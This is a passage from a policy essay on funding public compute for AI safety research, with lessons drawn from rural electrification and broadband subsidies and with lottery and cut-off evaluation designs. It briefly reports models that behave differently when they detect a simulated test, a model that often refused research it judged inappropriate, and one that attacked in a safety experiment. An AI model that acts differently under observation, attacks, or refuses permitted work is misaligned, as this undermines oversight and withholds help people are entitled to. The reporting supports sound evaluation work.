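Simulation has its own drawback, because a model that detects it may behave differently. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it detected the simulation too often. Some tests will probably have to use real connections, under close monitoring and at an institution with a security team, which a typical university department lacks.

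Security is also the main reason a public machine is of little use for research on unreleased models. If a company sent its weights to a university and somebody stole them, the company could not get them back. It is safer for the company to keep the weights where they are and let approved researchers send in experiments. NDIF proposes its software for this purpose, since it lets people examine and alter a hosted model without holding a copy. Very detailed access might still help someone reconstruct parts of the model, so the host would have to log and limit requests.

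### A levy or a duty on AI companies

Companies already fund AI safety research voluntarily. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money is useful, but grantees know that a company can stop giving if they publish something it dislikes. A compulsory levy would remove that pressure.

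American telecommunications companies have paid such a levy since the 1990s. The Universal Service Fund takes a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international services and spends roughly $8 billion a year on E-Rate, rural networks and discounts for poor households. The companies generally pass the charge on to their customers. The fund doesn't depend on Congress voting money each year, which helps explain why E-Rate has lasted for more than 25 years, while the Affordable Connectivity Program closed when its appropriation ran out.

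The fund's weakness is that it taxes telephone revenue, which has shrunk, and exempts broadband revenue, so the rate has risen from about 6 per cent in 2000 to more than 35 per cent in 2025. A levy on large training runs could have the same problem if companies shifted their spending to inference. A levy on data centres would give them a reason to build abroad.

Lighthouses may be a better model. Tan and colleagues mention the "light dues" that shipowners pay towards them as one way AI might eventually be financed. Britain collects these dues when a ship calls at a port, so owners can't avoid them by registering the ship elsewhere. The equivalent for AI would be a levy on sales in the country, wherever the company keeps its chips. Shipowners also benefit directly from the lights. AI companies would benefit somewhat from published safety methods, but less from research that exposes their own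 faults.

Even a rate of 0.01% on the $670 billion that the largest American companies expect to spend on computing clusters in 2026 would raise $67 million, nearly twice the Alignment Project's total. Cash would be better than donated compute, because a company choosing what to donate would offer the chips its customers want least.

No British law requires AI companies to give researchers access to their models, so public funding cannot guarantee it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists this among AISI's main weaknesses, since the institute can neither compel disclosure nor block a release. In practice, companies have often cooperated. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a preview version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found no sabotage of safety research, although the model often refused to help with research it considered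 inappropriate. However, AISI is a national institute with £360 million behind it, and can negotiate for access in a way that a university group can't.

A duty of access could begin by requiring each of the largest developers to keep one superseded model running and let approved researchers examine its internal states through an interface like NDIF's. Researchers outside Anthropic could then repeat the introspection test on a Claude model. The hardware would cost about $1.3 million even if the model needed 16 chips.

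Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets. The objection has merit because internal states can reveal a good deal about how a model was trained. Companies might also pick the old model that revealed least, so an independent body would have to choose. Old models are also an imperfect guide to new ones. Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the AISI experiment that Mythos 5 failed badly, and researchers who could study only the older model would not have known this. A company might withdraw from a small country that imposed the duty by itself, so Britain would probably need to act with the European Union or the United States.

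## Testing whether access changed the research

Public compute is worth paying for only if people use it to do research they would not otherwise have done. Usage records can't show whether this happened, because a group that used all its GPU-hours and published three papers might have produced the same papers using rented chips.

A before-and-after count can credit a programme with changes it did little to cause. The number of American homes and businesses eligible for BEAD's broadband money fell by more than half between 2022 and spring 2026, but BEAD made its first connection only in May 2026. Bauer, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation and Broadband Policy*, attribute the fall to private investment, other subsidies, and a rule change that counted some wireless service as adequate.

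To find out what a programme caused, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by comparing people who got the service with very similar people who did not. Economists have tried several ways of making this comparison for rural electrification.

### How economists measured the effects of electricity

Kitchens and Fishback studied the REA's first loans. In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017) followed American counties over 70 years. In *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, Burlig and Preonas (2024) evaluated the national scheme that India began in 2005. The table compares the results of these three studies with those of the Kenyan price experiment.

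| Study | Comparison | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens and Fishback | 1,377 US counties with larger, smaller or no REA loans | 1929–1940 | Higher farm output and land values, little effect outside farming |
| Lewis and Severnini | 2,162 rural US counties that came close to a large power plant earlier or later | 1930–2000 | Higher property values but not incomes at first, more people and jobs later |
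| Burlig and Preonas | Indian villages above and below a population cut-off, and districts that joined earlier or later | 3–5 years after funding | No clear gain in small villages, probably large gains in bigger ones |
| Lee and colleagues | Kenyan households offered different prices at random | Up to 32 months | No meaningful effect |

Kitchens and Fishback compared changes within each county, allowing for its distance from the grid, its economy before the loans and the money it received from other New Deal programmes. The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, was associated with about 5 per cent more output per farm. Because of the Depression, output per farm still fell by 5 per cent in the counties that got loans, but without the REA it would have fallen by about 10 per cent.

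The REA may have lent to counties that were already doing better, so the two economists checked whether its later loans were correlated with growth in the 1920s, before the agency existed. After the same adjustments, they were not. This is reassuring, but farmers who were organised enough to form a cooperative might also have recovered faster from the Depression, and a test on the 1920s would not detect that.

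Lewis and Severnini used the location of power plants to study how electricity affected farming counties. Companies built large plants to serve cities, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the output, so it was mostly chance whether a farming county ended up near one. Counties near a plant kept more of their farm population, and their farmland and houses gained value, but pay did not rise. Lewis and Severnini calculate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 per cent of its yearly income for electricity. About 60 per cent of the benefit came from better living conditions, such as electric light and pumped water, and the rest from more productive farming.

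The 24 per cent figure depends on a fragile calculation. Being ten miles closer to a plant raised land values by 0.45 per cent and the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point. Dividing the first number by the second implies that electrifying every farm in a county would more than double the value of its land. If a nearby plant also brought even a few jobs or slightly better roads, the result would be much too high, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

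In India, only villages with a neighbourhood of at least 300 people qualified for the first wave of the scheme. A village of 305 people is much like one of 295, so a sudden difference between them a few years later is probably due to the scheme. Nobody could have inflated the numbers to qualify, because they came from a census taken four years before the government announced the scheme.

Burlig and Preonas found that qualifying for the programme raised the share of villages with electricity for businesses by about 4 percentage points. They could rule out that it raised spending per person by more than 2 per cent. This is weaker evidence about the effect of electricity itself, because many villages just below the cut-off already had some power and many just above it still lacked a full supply. When Burlig and Preonas scaled up their results to full electrification, they could rule out only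 gains above about 26 per cent.

Their comparison of districts that joined the scheme at different times gave a different result for larger villages. Full electrification nearly doubled spending per person there, although the margin of error ranges from a substantial fall to more than a tripling. The number of firms also grew by about 10 per cent in villages of more than 3,000 people.

Larger villages also cost less per person to electrify. India's standard fixed cost of 1.8 million rupees per village works out at 6,000 rupees per person in a village of 300 and 900 in a village of 2,000. Burlig and Preonas estimate a yearly return over 20 years of zero for a village of 300, 13 per cent for one of 1,000 and 33 per cent for one of 2,000. The 13 per cent figure is doubtful, because their estimates from household spending imply that a village of 1,000 has less than a one-in-ten chance of recovering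 its costs.

### Why the results differ

Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues tested whether disappointing studies of electrification had ended too soon, as its supporters often argue. For *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, they returned to 41 communities up to ten years after the grid arrived. Only 51 per cent of households had a connection. Connected households used an average of 8 kilowatt-hours a month, and records of electricity purchases showed no growth over time. The study has no comparison group without electricity, so it can't measure the effect on incomes, but families that use so little power are unlikely to have gained much from it.

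The American results also give little support to the excuse that benefits take time to appear. Farm output responded within five years of the first REA loans. *Powering Up Productivity*, a study of American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940, also found rapid, lasting gains. Population growth took longer. By 2000, counties that gained a nearby power plant in the 1930s had 15 per cent more people than similar counties that gained one in the 1940s or 1950s. Some of those extra people presumably moved from the counties that waited, so the country as a whole gained less than the comparison suggests.

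Productive use of electricity explains more. American farmers used it to milk cows, pump water and heat chicken coops. In Rwanda, only 4.5 per cent of connected households used an electric appliance to earn money. But much of the American benefit was comfort at home. Poor families value that too, and the Kenyan households could have shown it by paying more for a connection.

The larger difference may be in what electrical equipment people could afford. Rwandan families spent about 2 per cent of their budgets on electricity, so its price was probably not what limited their use. From 1934, US federal agencies helped households borrow for wiring and appliances. American factories bought new equipment and reorganised their work when they electrified.

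Local demand matters as well, because a workshop with a new motor needs customers, and a village of 300 poor farmers has few. India's scheme coincided with a boom in guar, a crop that fracking companies use as a thickener. *Fracking, farmers, and rural electrification in India* (Fetter and Usmani, 2024) found that electrification greatly increased non-farm employment in the guar-growing region and had almost no effect elsewhere.

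The way an agency selects places to electrify can raise a study's estimate of the benefits in two ways. The agency may choose places that would have grown anyway, which makes electricity look more useful than it is. It may also choose places that can make good use of electricity, in which case the gain is real but would be smaller elsewhere. The REA's preference for borrowers near the grid could have had both effects. Politics can also affect selection. In Kenya, areas that supported the government got 35 to 42 per cent more electrification than the official formula implied, according to *The Distribution of Power* (Wolfram, Berkouwer and colleagues, 2024).

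Selection bias probably explains part of the gap between the American and Kenyan results, but not all of it, because Burlig and Preonas found both kinds of result within one programme in one country. The value of a connection seems to depend largely on incomes, equipment and nearby customers. Research groups differ just as much in the resources they can combine with computing access, so a compute programme could have a large effect in one department and none in another, which an average would not show.

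### Evidence from subsidised broadband

The best evidence on subsidised broadband comes from a study of Internet Essentials, a plan costing about $10 a month that the cable company Comcast began offering low-income families in 2011. Zuo (2021) compared eligible and ineligible people, in areas where Comcast had more or less coverage, before and after the plan began. A local boom that helped everyone would not distort this comparison, but one that helped only poor families in Comcast's areas would. According to Bauer and colleagues' summary of the study, employment and earnings rose among eligible people, mainly because more of them joined the labour force and fewer were unemployed.

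The contrast with Rwanda fits the idea that an internet connection is useful only when other resources are in place. An unemployed person in an American city who gets online can apply for jobs that already exist.

Bauer and colleagues at Michigan State University propose assessing BEAD in three phases. States would first track construction, then the effects on access and use statewide, and eventually wider results such as jobs and health. They want states to publish data for each location, and to add prices and the share of households that subscribe, neither of which the required federal reports include.

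BEAD's effects are hard to measure. They may take years to appear, the newly connected homes are scattered, and there is no obvious comparison group because the programme is meant to reach every eligible location. Comparisons around an eligibility threshold might work in some cases, but BEAD's threshold is based on speeds that internet providers report, so it would be less reliable than India's population threshold.

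A compute programme has an advantage here because the many applicants it turns away can serve as a comparison group, provided it keeps their proposals and scores and follows them afterwards. It should also follow the winners after their awards end. Bauer and colleagues cite research finding that, after an earlier rural broadband subsidy ended, many funded homes did not get the promised speeds.

### Existing evaluations of research computing

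Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of public research computing. The available evaluations answer easier questions.

*Use of accounting concepts to study research*, the study of America's XSEDE service, valued everything XSEDE provided at what a commercial supplier would charge. Its cautious estimate was a return of $1.87 per dollar spent, and its preferred estimate was $3.24. This shows that XSEDE delivered its services cheaply, but not that researchers would have bought them at market prices or that their work improved. By the same method, a free connection in Kenya would be worth the standard price of $398 even to a household that would not have paid half of that.

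Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, compared American universities with and without powerful computers of their own. Those with such computers turned their resources into research more efficiently in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and evolutionary biology, but not in computer science or economics. This is plausible for the period, when chemists relied on supercomputers and most computer scientists did not. But universities that buy supercomputers usually have ambitious scientists already, so the computers may not explain the difference. AI has also changed what computer scientists need since the study was published.

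### Better outcomes than the number of papers

The usual measure of success is the number of papers that acknowledge using the machine. This includes papers that would have been published without it. It also rewards a group for dividing one project into three papers, and gives no credit for a careful experiment that found nothing.

Comparing winners' papers with losers' papers only partly solves the problem. A leading conference has limited room, so a paper that gets in with the help of free compute may push out one by a group that was turned down. The gap between winners and losers then widens by two papers, although the total has not changed. A group may also drop another project to use its award before the hours expire, which raises its output on the public machine and lowers it elsewhere.

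A programme could use four other outcomes. It should choose the main one before making any awards, because someone who tests a dozen outcomes will probably find one that improved by chance.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New institutions publishing | A first AI paper with a lead author from the institution, within three years | A partner at a large university did most of the work |
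| Work that could not otherwise have run | Whether the applicant completed the experiment in the proposal, with or without the award | Applicants propose something easy |
| Replication | Whether an independent team gets the main result again from the released code and data | Groups release only their safest results |
| Adoption of safety findings | Whether a developer or testing institute documents that it uses the method | Adoption is slow, and companies may keep it private |

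Whether applicants complete their proposed experiments is probably the best main outcome to measure. Each proposal already describes the planned work, so two years later, reviewers who don't know who won access could judge from papers, code and a short report whether the applicant did it. If winners and losers complete their experiments equally often, the machine made little difference to whether that work happened, even if it was heavily used.

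The evaluation needs the same information from applicants who received compute and those who were rejected, but rejected applicants have little reason to fill in a form. A programme could make a later report a condition of applying, pay applicants for the time it takes, and check public records for anyone who doesn't reply. Otherwise, the rejected applicants who respond may be mainly those who found compute elsewhere, which would make the award look less useful than it was.

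### Comparing proposals just above and below the cut-off

A programme that funds proposals strictly by score can copy the Indian method. Suppose the money runs out at 7.0 out of 10. Proposals that scored 7.1 and 6.9 are probably about equally good, but only those that scored 7.1 get GPU-hours. The evaluator plots later results against scores and draws one line through the winners and another through the losers. The gap between the lines at 7.0 is the estimated effect of the award.

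The method fails if officials can move a favoured proposal above the cut-off, or if winners also get something else, such as a research grant. It also measures the effect of access only for proposals near the cut-off. The best proposals might gain much more from an award, or they might gain nothing because the applicants would have found computing time elsewhere.

A bigger difficulty is that a compute call may receive only 200 proposals in all, whereas India had more than 10,000 villages close to its cut-off. Under this method, the score alone decides which proposals win, so it is hard to separate the effect of the award from that of the score. If scores are spread evenly and the cut-off is in the middle, the method needs about four times as many proposals as a lottery to measure an effect equally well.

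### Using a lottery among near-equal proposals

A partial lottery like UKRI's avoids that problem because chance decides which middle-tier proposals win. With enough proposals in the draw, winners and losers will be similar on average in ability, ambition and everything else, so later differences between them are probably due to the award.

Where UKRI has drawn lots for access, it may already have most of what it needs for an experiment, without having planned one. It would need to keep a list of everyone who entered the draw and check two years later what research they had done.

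Suppose 200 proposals enter the draw and half of them win. Evaluators often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary between groups. They also choose a power, which is the chance that the study will detect a real effect of a given size. For 80 per cent power and the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the smallest effect the study can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

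The 2.8 combines the allowance for false alarms (1.96) with the allowance for statistical power (0.84). The two fractions come from the 100 winners and 100 losers. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations is fairly large. For example, if 30 per cent of losers complete their experiment, about 49 per cent of winners would have to do so for the study to detect the difference reliably.

Rarer outcomes are harder to test. If 2 per cent of the losing safety projects produced a method that a company adopted, the share among winners would have to reach roughly 12 per cent for a single round to detect a difference. A single round therefore can't reasonably test adoption, and an evaluator would have to follow individual safety findings and ask developers what changed their practice. That is weaker evidence than a lottery, but better than treating a lack of statistical evidence as a sign that the research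 had no use.

Programmes can detect smaller effects by combining several calls for proposals or by collecting data on each group's earlier work. With 200 proposals, the smallest detectable effect is 0.4 standard deviations. Combining calls to reach 800 proposals would halve that to 0.2. If the data on earlier work explains half of the variation in later results, the smallest detectable effect with 200 proposals falls to about 0.28.

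Results for subgroups will be much less precise. If half the applicants are from first-time institutions, a lottery among those 100 can detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. A programme meant mainly to help such institutions should therefore hold a separate draw with enough of them to detect an effect, instead of looking for one in this subgroup after a general lottery has found none.

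Winning the lottery is not the same as having compute, much as qualifying for India's scheme was not the same as having electricity. Some winners will never log in, and some losers will rent chips or use a friend's cluster. Suppose 90 per cent of winners and 40 per cent of losers get the computing they asked for. The award has then changed access for only half of the groups, and the effect of having compute is

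effect of winning ÷ (0.9 − 0.4)

or twice the measured effect of winning. A minister who is deciding whether to continue the awards should look mainly at the effect of winning. The larger figure is for researchers who want to know how much compute matters.

Some losing applicants will have good proposals. Offering them awards the following year would remove the comparison group just as the first results appeared, so a programme could wait two years before making those offers.

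The test should cost a small fraction of the value of the compute. If 100 winners receive an average of 80,000 GPU-hours, they will use 8 million, as many as Britain's whole open access call offered. At £1.57 per GPU-hour, that is worth about £12.6 million. If two reviewers each spend half a day on each of the 200 projects, the review will take 200 working days and cost around £80,000 at a specialist's salary. Collecting the reports would add to that cost.

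### When a sponsor should stop

A sponsor should decide before the draw how large an effect would justify the cost. An award of 80,000 GPU-hours costs about £126,000. If winning raises the share of experiments completed by 20 percentage points, the programme must fund five awards for each extra completed experiment, at a cost of about £630,000. If the gain is only 10 points, each extra completed experiment costs about £1.26 million.

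The sponsor can compare that price with other ways of supporting research, and the comparison is more reliable if some applicants in the draw receive cash of the same value instead of GPU-hours. Dividing 200 proposals equally among compute, cash and nothing would raise the smallest detectable effect to about 0.48 standard deviations, so this version needs several rounds of the draw. If cash produces at least as many completed experiments as compute, the sponsor should stop buying chips for these users and give them grants instead.

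One disappointing round is not enough to close a programme. If 200 proposals show no measured difference between winners and losers, the true gain could still be as much as 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 800 proposals. If the sponsor had decided that a gain below 10 points did not justify the money, only the 800-proposal result would be a good reason to end that type of award.

The sponsor's next step should depend on why the result was poor. If most winners never ran their jobs, the offer failed, but compute might still be useful. The sponsor could pay for engineers and run one more round. If losers completed the same experiments on machines they found elsewhere, free compute mostly saved the winners money, and the sponsor should move the hours to groups with fewer alternatives. If winners used their hours well and still achieved no more than losers after several rounds,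 the sponsor should not order the next generation of chips for that purpose. It can keep running the existing machine as long as that costs less than renting, or offer the time to other users.
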